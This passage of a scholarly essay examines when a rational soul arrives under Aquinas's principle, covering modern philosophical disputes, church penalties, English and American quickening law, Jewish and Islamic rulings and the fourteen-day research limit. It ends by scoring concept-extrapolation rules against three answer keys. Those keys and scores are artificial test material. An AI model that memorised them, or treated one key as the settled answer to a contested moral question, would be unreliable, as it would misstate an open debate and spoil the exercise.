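Haldane and Lee also list Aquinas's reasons for thinking ensoulment was delayed. He thought that the father was the only active cause, that the mother's blood was not even alive, and that the starting material was therefore far from being a human body. He also held that nature generally completes things gradually. Haldane and Lee accept this rule but reject the other three beliefs. An egg is a living, highly organized cell, and they suggest that much of the gradual preparation Aquinas expected happens while the egg and sperm are forming, before they meet.

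This explains well why Aquinas gave the semen such a large role. The last step, from an embryo that builds a human body to an embryo that has a human soul, is harder to accept. A mouse embryo builds a mouse brain without a rational soul, so building a brain does not look like a rational activity. Haldane and Lee need the old rule about causes to take this step. Shannon and Wolter (1990), in *Reflections on the Moral Status of the Pre-Embryo*, see no reason to think that the chemistry of early development requires a human soul. They prefer a model from Bonaventure, a Franciscan contemporary of Aquinas, who thought that matter already contains something that becomes the new form, as a rosebud becomes a rose.

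Shannon and Wolter also question whether the early embryo directs itself. They cite the researchers Carlos Bedate and Robert Cefalo, who argued that the embryo needs further information from the mother, and they point out that a fertilized egg can turn into a hydatidiform mole. Johnson (1995), in *Delayed Hominization*, replies that a typical mole never had a normal nucleus with contributions from both parents. He also argues that an embryo can use the mother's molecules and still direct its own development. Even the first division, which depends heavily on material stored in the egg, does not proceed normally without the embryo's nucleus.

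### Organs for thinking

Pasnau starts from the rational soul's function, which is to think. On Aquinas's theory, thinking needs images from the senses. In his book on Aquinas's account of human nature, Pasnau distinguishes a capacity "in hand" from a capacity to develop one. A fertilized egg has only the second. He thinks it would be pointless for God to supply a rational soul months before it could do anything rational.

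Pasnau adds that people who think the soul is present from conception have adopted Descartes's view that soul and body are two separate things. He asks why God should wait even for conception if a single cell can have a rational soul. On Aquinas's theory, the soul is the form of a particular kind of body, and there must be some limit on what that body can be like. In his later reply to Haldane and Lee, Pasnau argues that the rational soul arrives around the middle of the second trimester.

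Haldane and Lee answer that a person can reject the demand for a finished brain and still set limits, since an unfertilized egg or a stone also fails their second requirement. They also deny that an early soul would be idle, because on their account it builds the body.

Newborn babies remain a difficulty for Pasnau, who himself cites research that puts the start of conceptual thought at least three to six months after birth. Pasnau thinks Aquinas drew the boundary generously, but Haldane and Lee reply that doing so does not remove the inconsistency.

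Pasnau could instead require the organs of thought to be present but not yet mature. Haldane and Lee reject this option in a footnote, saying that function is the standard of an organ's completeness, so an organ that cannot yet work is not fully present. That seems too strict. A newborn girl's ovaries will not release an egg for a decade or more, yet any anatomist would say that she has ovaries. If immature organs count, ensoulment could come after the single-cell stage but before the brain can handle concepts, as it does on Amerini's view that the principal vital organs must have formed.

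### Whether a soul can build its own body

More than thirty years before this exchange, Donceel had criticized the idea that the soul builds the body. He compares the soul to the shape of a statue, which exists only in the finished statue and cannot carve it. Fienus and his successors still called the soul the form of the body but treated it as the sculptor. Donceel thinks this change, made under Descartes's influence, explains why the belief in ensoulment at conception survived after biologists had abandoned the idea of a miniature body.

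Aquinas supports Donceel in *Contra Gentiles*, where he says that the begetter's soul, not the embryo's own, forms the main parts of the body. Donceel thinks the claim that the begetter's soul forms them rests on mistaken biology and must be dropped, but that the claim that the embryo's own soul does not form them follows from Aquinas's theory of form and remains true.

Donceel then has to explain what does build the body. He says that physical and biological factors explain the process embryologists observe, and that God enables those factors to produce something greater than they could alone. He takes the second idea from the Jesuits Pierre Teilhard de Chardin and Karl Rahner. Readers who do not share it are left with the ordinary biological explanation. That may be enough for them, but Haldane and Lee would say that it does not identify a cause as perfect as its effect.

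Donceel's positive case depends on what he calls common-sense knowledge that at the start of pregnancy there is no body with sense organs and a brain. Aquinas knew this as well as we do, and learning about chromosomes does not change it. Donceel does not require actual thinking, since people who are asleep or have fainted remain persons, but he points out that they still have the organs. He requires the senses, the nervous system, the brain and especially the cortex, and says he is certain only that several weeks must pass.

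He also argues that having human genes, or the power to become a person, is not enough to make something a person. A heart kept alive for transplant has human chromosomes but is not one. He expected that scientists might one day produce a new individual from an unfertilized egg or a white blood cell, which the cloning of Dolly the sheep later partly confirmed, and he asked whether such cells have souls.

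### Active capacity and passive potential

Haldane and Lee answer cases like these in their second article. They accuse Pasnau of confusing a passive potentiality with an active capacity. A block of marble can become a statue if somebody carves it. An embryo needs warmth and food, but it develops itself. A blood cell is more like the marble, since a scientist has to turn it into something else before it can develop into a person.

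Haldane and Lee draw three further distinctions. One is between having a power and being the instrument of something else that has it. Pasnau had compared DNA to the formative power in semen, because both contain a plan for the body. Haldane and Lee object that the semen's power belonged to the father and disappeared when its work was done, whereas DNA belongs to the new organism and stays in it for life. DNA also differs from a blueprint, since a builder does not make the blueprint part of the house.

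There are two kinds of causal series. In the first, the original cause must keep acting, as when a hand moves a stick that moves a stone, and the stone stops if the hand does. In the second, it need not, so a grandfather can be dead when his son has a child. Aquinas's account of conception requires a series of the first kind, with the father acting through his semen throughout. But an embryo can develop after both its parents have died, which fits the second kind better.

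Finally, they separate sensing from conceptual thought. A second-trimester fetus may be developing the connections it needs to feel or hear, but these do not enable it to form concepts. If Pasnau holds that sensing is enough, they can ask why, since animals can sense too, and if he holds that it is not, he faces the difficulty about newborns again.

The distinction between active and passive capacities shows why an embryo differs from an egg, a heart or a blood cell. It is a weaker reply to Pasnau's basic point, because an active capacity to develop a brain is still not a capacity to think. Eberl's student of Spanish, similarly, does the learning himself but cannot yet hold a conversation. Haldane and Lee could reply that the student already has a human power to learn languages and that the embryo's power is natural in the same way. But the student has a brain, and the original question was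 whether an embryo without one can have such a power.

### Would Aquinas change his mind?

Payne thinks that Aquinas would now place ensoulment at conception. He cites Aquinas's statement that nobody can judge a thing perfectly without knowing everything that belongs to its nature. A philosopher who believed this would have wanted to know about genetics. Payne takes the zygote's genetic organization to be the suitable organization that Aquinas required, because it can direct all later development. In his example, a zygote is not a potential starling, but it is a potential professor because it is already human.

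Payne is surely right that Aquinas would have revised something, but his explanation of Aquinas's original mistake is less convincing. He says that Aquinas thought the soul arrived after conception because human embryos look like those of other animals, but in *Contra Gentiles* Aquinas argued from what an embryo has the power to do. Donceel's transplanted heart is also a problem for any appeal to genetic organization alone. Payne can answer that a heart does not direct the development of a whole body, but then his argument rests on the power of self-direction, and the genes are only evidence of that power.

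Eberl has applied the principle twice, with different results. In 2000 he placed the start of a human person at about the second week, because an earlier embryo may still split into twins. He later moved it to conception, arguing that the embryo already has an active potentiality for thought. He had changed his view of what twinning implies, although the basic facts about it were the same.

### Embryos that can still split

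Shannon and Wolter begin from Boethius's definition of a person as an individual substance of a rational nature. They argue that an early embryo is not yet an individual. It may divide into two, and in a few documented cases two have recombined into one. Its cells are also totipotent, so each could still develop into a complete organism. They conclude that there is no individual, and so no person, until about two or three weeks after fertilization.

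They find the alternative, that a soul is present from fertilization, hard to describe. If the embryo splits, how is that soul related to the second twin? If two embryos merge, what happens to the extra soul? They also ask about freezing, which stops all the embryo's activity, and about early loss. By their figures, only about 45% of fertilized eggs come to term, which makes Anselm's worry about lost souls more pressing. Johnson replies to this last point that infant mortality has at times approached or exceeded 50%, and nobody concluded that infants have no souls.

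Haldane and Lee reply to the main argument by comparing the embryo to a flatworm. If someone cuts a flatworm in two, both halves can grow into whole flatworms, but there was only one flatworm before the cut. Likewise, an embryo's ability to become two does not show that it was never one organism. They add that if the embryo's cells were independent, each should regularly develop by itself. Since the cells normally produce one body together, Haldane and Lee conclude that something must be restraining and coordinating them.

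Johnson adds that neighbouring cells exchange small molecules through channels in their membranes, and that they differ in position and in which part of the egg's contents they inherited. He calls them "potentially totipotential" because each can become a separate organism only after it has left the group. He says the group must be either an organism or a heap, and he takes it to be an organism because a heap would not attach itself to the wall of the womb and start making a placenta.

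He also looks for something in the embryo that coordinates the rest, as the brain does later. Doctors treat the death of the brain as the end of the body's unity, and he expects the beginning of that unity to involve a similar centre of control. He does not know which cells could fill this role, but he suggests the descendants of whichever cell divides first at the two-cell stage, or a group of cells acting together.

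In *Delayed Hominization*, a reply to Johnson's paper of the same main title, Shannon (1996) calls the choice between an organism and a heap a false dilemma. He accepts that the early embryo is a living organism with its own biological unity. But he reserves "individual" for something that yields only parts when divided, and an early embryo can yield two new wholes. He thinks the embryo needs no centre of control because the genetic code directs its growth.

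Shannon's test is clear, but it has the odd result that an adult flatworm is not an individual either, because it can split into two whole worms. He could accept this and say that persons need a stronger kind of unity than worms do. He would then have to explain why, because a definition of "individual" that excludes anything able to split already contains his conclusion.

### When and how often they split

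Identical twins account for about four in every thousand deliveries, and this rate varies little around the world. Johnson, writing in the 1990s, put it at 2.5 per thousand births. The true rate of splitting must be higher, since some twins die before anyone detects them. Splitting is more common after fertility treatment, occurring in one or two percent of pregnancies.

Embryologists usually infer the date of a split from the membranes that the twins share.

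| Estimated time of the split | What the twins share | Approximate share of identical twins |
|---|---|---|
| Before day 4 | Neither placenta nor inner sac | Under a third |
| Days 4 to 8 | A placenta, but not an inner sac | About two thirds |
| Days 8 to 13 | A placenta and an inner sac | A few percent |
| After about day 13 | Parts of their bodies, if the split is incomplete | Very rare |

Nobody has watched these splits happen in the womb, and the timetable is only approximate. Doctors have transferred single five-day-old embryos that later became identical twins with separate placentas, although the timetable places such splits earlier. The earliest limit on the twinning argument is therefore uncertain, but its usual end, at about two weeks, fits the observations fairly well.

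Johnson thinks twinning is so rare that we should treat it as an accident and not draw general conclusions from it. He cites a hypothesis of the geneticist Judith Hall, in which a mutation in one cell leads the others to reject it, and the rejected cell starts a second embryo. On that account, one twin would be the original embryo and the other an offshoot. A 2021 study of identical twins by Icelandic geneticists gives this idea limited support. In about 15% of pairs, one twin had a substantial number of early mutations that the other lacked, which suggests that this twin grew from a single cell or a few closely related ones. Most pairs showed no such clear imbalance.

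### Which twin was the embryo?

The theologian Jean Porter, in *Individuality, Personal Identity, and the Moral Status of the Preembryo*, accepts Johnson's evidence that the early embryo is an individual organism, but denies that this makes it the same individual as the child who is later born. If an embryo splits and becomes Sue and Sarah, it cannot be identical to both, since they are two people. Nothing makes one a better candidate than the other, so it was neither. While twinning is still possible, therefore, we cannot say that an embryo is definitely the same individual as a particular future person.

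Porter's argument does not depend on how often embryos split, so Johnson's point about rarity does not affect it. Hall's hypothesis might affect it, because an original and an offshoot are not equally good candidates. But Porter needs only some embryos to split equally, and the Icelandic results don't rule that out.

The difficult step is from embryos that split to embryos that do not. If an embryo never divides, there is no Sarah to compete with Sue, and it is unclear why a division that did not occur should prevent the embryo from having been Sue. Porter acknowledges this argument but isn't convinced by it. She also considers a science-fiction case in which she might divide into two people, even though she is a person now. She answers that many philosophers doubt that persons can divide, and that those who think they can tend to give up the traditional idea of a person as a single lasting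 substance. This helps her against a Catholic opponent, but it doesn't explain why an embryo that never divides could not have been Sue.

Porter's other objection does not depend on twinning. Johnson reasons that the embryo is a person because it is an individual member of a species with a rational nature. Porter replies that a typical feature of a species need not belong to every member. An early embryo and an infant with anencephaly both lack the physical basis for rational activity, while a sleeper has it but is not using it. Pasnau and Donceel make the same point.

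She also warns against treating the twinning argument as a revival of the medieval one. Medieval theologians asked when a body could support a rational soul, whereas most modern defenders of a later date ask when the embryo becomes identical with the future child. She says the medieval standard would put the date at about twenty weeks, well after the two weeks that the twinning argument gives.

### Where the parties disagree

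The table applies each author's view to the six cases. Shannon and Wolter have two entries because they date a nervous system that could support rational activity to the eighth week in one passage and the twentieth in another.

| Author | What a suitable body needs | First of the six cases with a soul |
|---|---|---|
| Haldane and Lee | Enough organization to develop human organs by itself | Day 1 |
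| Payne | Human genetic organization that directs later development | Day 1 |
| Johnson | To be a living organism of the human species | Day 1 |
| Shannon and Wolter | Individuality, and a nervous system that could support rational activity | Day 60 or week 24 |
| Donceel | Senses, nervous system and especially a cortex | Week 17, on Payne's dating |
| Pasnau | Organs that can serve thought | Week 24 |

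Nobody in the table places ensoulment at day 16. Shannon and Wolter treat individuality as necessary for a person but not sufficient, so the twinning argument can rule out days 1 and 5 without showing that a soul is present on day 16. Someone who places ensoulment there needs a further reason to think that an individual without a brain can have a soul.

Haldane, Lee and Donceel agree that a fertilized human egg has no brain and that, if all goes well, it will develop one. They disagree about whether a rational soul directs that development or can arrive only after it. Haldane and Lee think only a human soul could direct the building of a human body, whereas Donceel thinks no soul can build the body of which it is the form. More embryology won't settle the disagreement, because both sides can accept any description of how the brain develops. Aquinas's principle therefore places ensoulment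 at conception only with an extra premise about what souls can cause.

The best medieval evidence on that premise is the passage in *Contra Gentiles* where Aquinas denies that the embryo's soul forms its body. It favours Donceel, especially since Aquinas argued there from the limits of nutrition, growth and the other powers, and not only from his theory of semen. His account of Christ's body also supports Donceel. If a body that could develop by itself were enough, the Holy Spirit would not have needed to form the whole body at once.

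But Aquinas also believed that another agent, the father, could build the embryo's organs, and modern embryology has ruled this out. Had he known this, he would have had to give up either his view of what an embryo's soul can do or his rule that the builder must be as perfect as what it builds. No known medieval text shows which he would have chosen. To find out, we would need his verdict on an embryo that starts without organs and makes them without its father's help, which he thought was impossible.

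## What churches, courts and regulators adopted

Popes, judges and legislators had to act before philosophers agreed. Bishops needed to know whom to excommunicate, judges whom to hang, and regulators when a laboratory had to end an experiment. The test treats their decisions as the correct answers, but few of those decisions are about the soul. Most set a penalty, restrict abortion or limit research, which an institution can do without a view on when the soul arrives.

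### Papal penalties from 1588 to 1869

In October 1588 Pope Sixtus V issued *Effraenatam*, a decree that punished abortion as homicide at every stage of pregnancy, whether the fetus was formed or unformed. As Jones notes, it also made excommunication automatic. Only the pope could lift it, unless the offender was dying. Sixtus wrote that abortion shut a soul out from the sight of God, which is a reason to punish killing a fetus that has a soul. But he set the same penalties for supplying potions that prevent conception, so the decree, like the older canon on sterility potions, can't be a ruling that the soul arrives at conception. *Roundup*, Heaney's list of his translations of church documents, also describes the law as penalizing both early abortion and contraception.

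The historian John Christopoulos describes the campaign behind the decree in *Abortion and the Confessional in Counter-Reformation Italy* (2018). Late sixteenth-century bishops and popes tried to stamp out abortion with shaming and increasingly severe punishments, but exposing the people involved caused social and practical problems. For example, a woman who needed absolution from Rome could hardly keep her abortion secret.

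In 1591 Gregory XIV limited the excommunication for abortion to cases where the fetus was animated, and let priests authorized by the local bishop lift it. Lopez, in *Pope Gregory XIV (1535-1591)*, says that Gregory supported Aristotle's distinction between animated and unanimated fetuses. Gregory did restore the distinction to the penal law, but his stated reason was that the harsher penalties had not had the effect Sixtus hoped for.

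The canon lawyer Roger Huser found in a 1942 study that Gregory set no date for animation, although some popular histories say he used quickening as the test. Parts of the study appear on a blog as Scriptural Mormonism's *Excerpts from Roger John Huser, The Crime of Abortion in Canon Law* (2025). According to Huser, the canonists agreed almost unanimously on the fortieth day for males and the eightieth for females. Aristotle gave ninety days for females, and the canonists' figure of eighty probably comes from Leviticus, which prescribes forty days of purification after the birth of a boy and eighty after the birth of a girl. If nobody could tell the sex of the fetus, the canonists used eighty days. This is better evidence of leniency under uncertainty than the lighter medieval penalties are, because the canonists had a specific doubt and resolved it in favour of the accused.

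The distinction disappeared again in 1869, when Pius IX published a new list of the offences that carried automatic excommunication. The list included procuring a successful abortion and did not mention animation. The decree does not state that human beings should be protected from the moment of conception, although *Pope Pius IX*, an encyclopedia entry, credits him with an edict saying so. According to Catholic Online, the decree's purpose was to simplify penalties that had accumulated over three hundred years and confused canonists and moralists.

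Catholic Culture's *The Roman Catholic Church and Abortion* separates the Church's moral law, which always treated abortion as a grave sin, from its penalties, which changed with cultural attitudes and scientific opinion, and when they proved ineffective. This distinction fits these three popes well, since the moral teaching did not relax when the penalties did. In 1679 Innocent XI condemned the view that a girl may have a very early abortion if discovery of the pregnancy would endanger her. The same list of errors includes the opinion that no fetus has a rational soul until birth. Condemning that opinion rules out birth as the time of ensoulment, but no earlier date.

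In 1713 the Holy Office required some reasonable basis for thinking that a fetus had a rational soul before it could be baptized. The 1917 Code of Canon Law required priests to baptize every miscarried fetus, however young, unconditionally if it was certainly alive and conditionally if that was doubtful. A priest who baptizes unconditionally assumes that the recipient can receive the sacrament, so the 1917 rule seems to presuppose that any living fetus has a soul. But the rule was an instruction to priests, and the Church did not turn it into a doctrine about when the soul arrives.

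### Catholic teaching since 1987

In 1987 the Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith addressed embryo research and fertility treatment in *Donum Vitae*. It required "unconditional respect" for the embryo from the moment the zygote has formed. It asked how a human individual could fail to be a human person but left the question unanswered, and said that the Church had not committed itself to a philosophical position on the matter.

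The Congregation went slightly further in *Dignitas Personae* (2008), which attributes to the embryo from the beginning "the dignity proper to a person". But the same document explains that *Donum Vitae* had deliberately avoided defining the embryo as a person. Żuradzki cites some commentators who think the Church was moving towards such a definition under John Paul II and then pulled back. He sees no substantial change between the 1974 declaration and 2008, because every document in between avoids the definition. The wording supports him, although it is strange to attribute "the dignity proper to a person" to something that may not be a person.

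*Dignitas Infinita*, which the same office published in April 2024, condemns abortion and surrogacy and affirms human dignity at every stage of development. It also does not say when ensoulment occurs. The Church has therefore settled how Catholics must treat a day-1 embryo but left the metaphysical question open.

### Quickening in English and American law

English courts considered quickening in death sentences as well as in abortion cases. A woman sentenced to death could have her execution postponed if a jury of women examined her and found that she was "quick with child". In the 1760s William Blackstone, whose *Commentaries* became the standard account of the common law, wrote that life begins in law "as soon as an infant is able to stir" in the womb. Taken literally, and with ultrasound used to detect movement, his wording now puts the line at about week six.

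Parliament first made abortion a statutory crime in 1803. Poisoning a woman to make her miscarry carried the death penalty if she was quick with child, and a maximum of fourteen years' transportation to a penal colony if she was not. The courts then had to decide what "quick" meant. In an 1811 trial, a woman swore that she had not felt the child move before she took the drug. The medical witnesses disagreed about when a fetus becomes quick, but the judge said this made no difference because the statute used the word in its ordinary sense, in which a woman was not quick until she had felt the child move. In 1838, when another woman asked for a stay of execution, a different judge said that "quick with child" meant having conceived.

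By then Parliament had abandoned the distinction. The Offences Against the Person Act of 1837 abolished the death penalty for abortion and set the same range of punishments for every stage of pregnancy, up to transportation for life. This made the law milder for late abortions and harsher for early ones.

Connecticut passed the first abortion statute in the United States in 1821. It applied only to women quick with child. Horatio Storer, a Boston physician, began a campaign against that limit in 1857. In 1859 an American Medical Association committee that he chaired blamed the frequency of abortion partly on a popular belief that the fetus is not alive before quickening. The committee considered this belief false because the fetus grows continuously and quickening is only something the mother feels. The Association asked the states to revise their laws. The Supreme Court's majority in *Dobbs*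 (2022) found that 28 of the 37 states punished abortion at any stage by 1868, though some scholars dispute that count.

Modern courts have usually avoided saying when a human life begins. The US Supreme Court declined to do so in *Roe v. Wade* (1973), and so did the European Court of Human Rights in 2004, which left the matter to individual countries. But in February 2024 the Supreme Court of Alabama ruled that frozen embryos outside the womb were "children" under a wrongful death law, and several fertility clinics stopped treating patients. Within three weeks the legislature gave clinics immunity from such lawsuits but did not change the court's definition. Gregory XIV had also solved a similar problem by changing the penalty.

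### The fourteen-day limit

An Ethics Advisory Board in the United States chose a limit for embryo research before British legislators did. In 1979 it approved research on spare embryos for up to fourteen days after fertilization. *The Embryo and the Fetus*, a survey in the journal *Theological Studies*, lists the Board's conditions: the research had to aim to improve infertility treatment, the egg and sperm had to come from a married couple, and the woman had to consent. The Board chose fourteen days because implantation is normally complete by then. The government let the Board lapse in 1980 and never approved its recommendations.

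In Britain, a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock reached the same 14-day limit in 1984 by different reasoning. It considered several stages, including the end of implantation and the beginnings of the nervous system, and chose the primitive streak, the line of cells that marks the body's future axis and appears at about day 15. An embryo can rarely split into twins after that stage, so the committee treated the streak as the start of individual development and set the limit just before it. Three members opposed all research on embryos.

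The Warnock committee explicitly declined to say when a person begins. It considered such questions a mixture of factual and moral judgment, and went straight to asking how people ought to treat an embryo. It also wanted a definite number of days, to reassure the public that research would have a limit. Warnock later defended the fourteen-day limit partly by saying that everybody can count to fourteen. The limit therefore permits research on day 5 and forbids it on day 16 without implying that the embryo acquires a soul in between.

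In *When Did I Begin?* (1988), the Australian priest Norman Ford argued that ensoulment cannot happen before the primitive streak appears, because until then there is no settled individual to receive a soul. He still accepted the Church's decision to protect the zygote. Ford agreed with the Warnock committee about the embryology, but he used the same marker to address when ensoulment could happen, a question the committee had put aside.

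When Parliament debated the proposal in 1990, Warnock thought John Habgood, the Archbishop of York, was the most effective speaker for a gradual view of the embryo. The resulting Act forbids keeping an embryo once the primitive streak has appeared, and presumes that this has happened by the end of fourteen days, not counting time spent frozen. The same Act set a 24-week limit for most abortions, largely because a fetus could survive outside the womb at about that age. Doctors count those weeks from the last menstrual period, so the limit falls about two weeks earlier than the week 24 case in the test.

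For decades no laboratory could keep a human embryo alive for the fourteen days the law allowed. In 2016 two groups came within a day or two of the limit and stopped because of it. Since then, scientists have argued for a longer period so that they can study the weeks when the organs begin to form and many pregnancies fail. The International Society for Stem Cell Research removed research beyond fourteen days from its list of prohibited work in 2021. The Health Council of the Netherlands recommended a 28-day limit in 2023, and Britain's fertility regulator backed the same limit in November 2024. Only Parliament can change the British limit, which was still fourteen days at the end of 2025.

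The case for a 28-day limit is based on what researchers could learn. Nobody claims to have found that the embryo settles into one individual later than Warnock's committee thought. If Parliament adopts the 28-day limit, it will do so without any change in the embryology that justified the current one.

### Jewish and Islamic rulings

The Talmud describes an embryo as "mere water" until the fortieth day in a rule about who may eat consecrated food. A priest's daughter whose husband came from outside the priesthood may eat it again after his death unless she is carrying his child, and the rabbis did not count a pregnancy of less than forty days. In another passage, Rabbi Judah the Prince says that the soul arrives when the embryo takes shape. A Roman emperor persuades him that it must arrive at conception, because an embryo without a soul would spoil, as unsalted meat does within three days.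 The rabbis did not base the law of abortion on this conclusion. Under the Mishnah, the older legal text on which the Talmud comments, a midwife may destroy a fetus to save a woman in labour until most of it has emerged.

Modern rabbis disagree about how far that permission extends. In the 1970s Moshe Feinstein, a leading American authority, classed abortion as a form of homicide and allowed it only to save the mother. Eliezer Waldenberg, in Jerusalem, allowed it as late as the seventh month for a fetus with Tay–Sachs disease, which kills children in their first years. Rabbis agree more about research. In 2001 two large American Orthodox organizations supported federal funding for stem-cell research on surplus embryos from fertility clinics. They held that a fertilized egg outside the womb does not have the full status of a person. The medieval verdicts had not settled whether being in a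 womb mattered.

Most Islamic jurists place ensoulment at 120 days, or about week 17. They base this on a widely accepted report in which Muhammad describes three stages of forty days, after which an angel breathes the spirit into the fetus. In another report, the angel comes after about forty-two nights. The 120-day date is close to when the woman first feels the fetus move, but the jurists who use it rely on the report rather than on movement. Ibn Qayyim, a fourteenth-century scholar, did connect ensoulment with movement. He held that the fetus grows like a plant before the spirit arrives, and afterwards has sensation and moves voluntarily.

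In 1990 the Islamic Fiqh Council in Mecca permitted abortion before 120 days if doctors confirmed a severe malformation, and after 120 days only to save the mother's life. The same year, a separate body in Jeddah, the International Islamic Fiqh Academy, told clinics to fertilize no more eggs than they needed and to leave any surplus embryos without medical care until they died. The Mecca council was more permissive in 2003 and let parents donate surplus embryos for stem-cell research.

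The table shows what each body decided and whether the decision gives a date for the soul.

| Body and date | Subject | Line | Does it date the soul? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixtus V, 1588 | Penalties for abortion and contraception | None | No |
| Gregory XIV, 1591 | Penalties for abortion | Animation | No; canonists supplied 40 and 80 days |
| British Parliament, 1803 | Penalties for abortion | Quickening | No |
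| British Parliament, 1837 | Penalties for abortion | None | No |
| Pius IX, 1869 | Penalties for abortion | None | No |
| Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith, 1987 and 2008 | Treatment of embryos, including research | Formation of the zygote | No; it declines to |
| British Parliament, 1990 | Research, and abortion | 14 days, and 24 weeks of pregnancy | No |
| American Orthodox organizations, 2001 | Research | Whether the embryo is in a womb | No |
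| Islamic Fiqh Council, 1990 | Abortion | 120 days | Yes, at 120 days |

Only one of the nine rows gives a time for ensoulment, and that time comes from a religious text that predates modern embryology by more than a thousand years.

### Whether embryology caused the changes

The test assumes that a change in the science forced people to reconsider an old concept, and Jones largely agrees. He thinks belief in delayed ensoulment was strongest in the thirteenth century and was arguably weakening by the sixteenth, after scholars had gone back to the Hebrew text of Exodus and to Augustine's own works and found little firm support for it in either. But he gives much more weight to the scientific revolution than to this scholarship, because it undermined Aristotle and led people to trace human life to fertilization. In his account, English criminal law in 1837 and canon law in 1869 were belatedly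 changed to match the biology.

The dates fit this account poorly. Sixtus V removed the distinction 239 years before von Baer saw a mammalian egg, and Gregory XIV restored it less than three years later, with no relevant discovery about embryos in between. It is easier to explain the removal by the campaign against abortion and the restoration by that campaign's failure.

Physicians also began arguing for very early ensoulment long before the main discoveries, without having seen a human egg or sperm. In 1620, Thomas Fienus dated ensoulment to the third day. He asked what builds the organs, ruled out the womb, the semen and other candidates, and concluded that only a soul inside the embryo could do it. He also rejected the succession of souls, so this soul had to be the rational one. Paolo Zacchia, a Roman physician whose treatise on legal medicine began to appear the following year, also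 rejected the succession and placed the arrival of the rational soul at conception.

Jones could reply that Fienus and Zacchia were part of the scientific change he describes, since they were physicians arguing about how an embryo forms and had stopped deferring to Aristotle. This seems right, but "embryology" in the explanation must then include doubts about the old theory as well as discoveries. Those doubts were enough to revive early ensoulment, and the later discoveries strengthened a view that already had defenders.

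Canon lawyers were slow to follow either the doubts or the discoveries. Huser names authors who kept the forty and eighty days as late as Alphonsus Liguori, who died in 1787, more than a century after Harvey dissected the king's deer. By 1869, von Baer had described the egg, and the British physician Martin Barry had reported in 1843 that he had found sperm inside rabbit eggs. But Hertwig's account of fertilization was still seven years away, and Pius IX gave no biological reason for his new list. The omission of "animated" is still some evidence for Jones, because a drafter who believed early and late abortions were different crimes would probably have kept the word, even in a simplified list.

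A religious cause is also possible. In 1854 Pius IX had defined the Immaculate Conception, the doctrine that Mary was free from original sin from the first instant of her conception. Jones notes that this is related to the timing of ensoulment, since Aquinas had argued that Mary could not have been made holy before she had a rational soul. However, the doctrine does not require an early soul. In 1661 Alexander VII had explained it as applying from the moment God created Mary's soul and infused it into her body, whenever that was.

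The reform of punishment explains the change in English law at least as much as biology does. Parliament was removing the death penalty from many crimes in 1837, and once early and late abortions no longer needed different punishments, there was little reason to make juries decide whether a woman had been quick. Doctors did find the term embarrassing by then, as Jones says, so the two explanations are compatible. The case for embryology is strongest in the American campaign, because Storer's committee said openly that the law rested on a mistake about the fetus. The historian James Mohr, in *Abortion in America* (1978), adds that trained physicians also wanted to drive out unlicensed competitors, and that some of them worried that native-born Protestant women were having too few children. He does not doubt that many also believed what they said about the fetus.

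The Anglican theologian Gordon Dunstan disagreed with Jones about how much of the older tradition survived, calling absolute protection of the embryo from the beginning virtually a creation of the later nineteenth century. Jones replies by citing a long series of condemnations of abortion at every stage, from the first Christian writings onward. The penalties for abortion support Dunstan's account, while its place in the list of sins supports Jones's. The dispute has affected legislation. Richard Harries, the Bishop of Oxford, used Dunstan's history in the House of Lords in 2001 to defend embryo research. He then chaired the Lords committee on stem cells, whose report has an appendix on how to read the Christian tradition.

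Comparing institutions that had the same science is another way to judge its influence. In 1990 Britain allowed scientists to create embryos for research, while Germany made it a crime to create any embryo without intending its birth. Jewish and Islamic authorities had access to the same embryology and mostly kept their thresholds of 40 and 120 days. At a symposium in Kuwait in 1985, Muslim physicians and jurists could not agree on whether modern findings called for an earlier date. Science clearly affected the Warnock committee, which could not have chosen the primitive streak without knowing that it existed, but Germany had the same knowledge and chose fertilization.

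Catholic writers' opinions about the soul probably followed the science more closely than the penal law did. In 1907 the Jesuit Charles Coppens wrote in the *Catholic Encyclopedia* that modern science had made it almost certain that one life principle is present from the first moment. Doctors of many faiths and none seemed to agree about where life starts. In 1948 the World Medical Association had them promise the utmost respect for human life "from the time of its conception". The Association changed this to "from its beginning" in 1983 and dropped the phrase in 2005, although biologists had not changed their minds about fertilization.

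## Scoring the rules against later endorsement

Later thinkers disagreed, so the test uses three answer keys. The conception key gives a yes for all six cases, which matches Haldane and Lee's conclusion and the protection that the Catholic Church demands for embryos. The fourteen-day key treats the British limit on embryo research as the point where protection begins, so it gives a no for days 1 and 5 and a yes from day 16 onwards. This is only one reading of the limit, and the Warnock committee did not claim it. The Pasnau key gives a yes only for week 24.

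### Counting the matches

A system that is cautious about applying the label "ensouled" applies it only at week 24. Its answers match the conception key on one case, the fourteen-day key on three (days 1 and 5, and week 24) and the Pasnau key on all six. A system that is cautious about applying the label "not a homicide to destroy" answers "ensouled" in every case. Its answers match the conception key on all six cases, the fourteen-day key on four (day 16 onwards) and the Pasnau key on one (week 24).

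The table also includes scores for the rule of choosing the simplest criterion, whose answer depends on the vocabulary, and for the two criteria that no rule selected.

| Answers, day 1 to week 24 | Criterion | Rules that give these answers | Conception key | Fourteen-day key | Pasnau key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 1 1 1 1 1 | Own power of development | Caution about "not a homicide to destroy"; simplest criterion in genetics | 6 | 4 | 1 |
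| 0 0 1 1 1 1 | Settled individuality | None | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| 0 0 0 1 1 1 | Organ form | Simplest criterion in medieval anatomy | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| 0 0 0 0 1 1 | Felt movement | None | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 0 0 0 0 0 1 | Organs needed for thought | Caution about "ensouled"; simplest criterion in neuroscience | 1 | 3 | 6 |

Every row matches every key on week 24, so that case adds one point to every score without distinguishing between the rows. A system that picked one of the five criteria at random would match the fourteen-day key on 4.4 cases on average, which is more than either form of caution matches.

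Comparing the rules by the sum of their three scores mostly rewards answers in the middle. The totals are 11, 13, 12, 11 and 10 from top to bottom. Because the criteria are nested, a row loses one point for every case between its first yes and the key's first yes, so the row closest to the middle key loses the fewest points in total. If we counted Haldane and Lee as one key and the Church as another, own power would rise from 11 to 17 and tie with settled individuality.

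### Rules that decline to answer

Splintering detection without a chosen vocabulary, keeping every extension, and asking the principal all begin by answering yes for week 24 and flagging the other five cases as contested. If we count only matches, each scores 1 on every key before any questions, as though "contested" were always a wrong answer.

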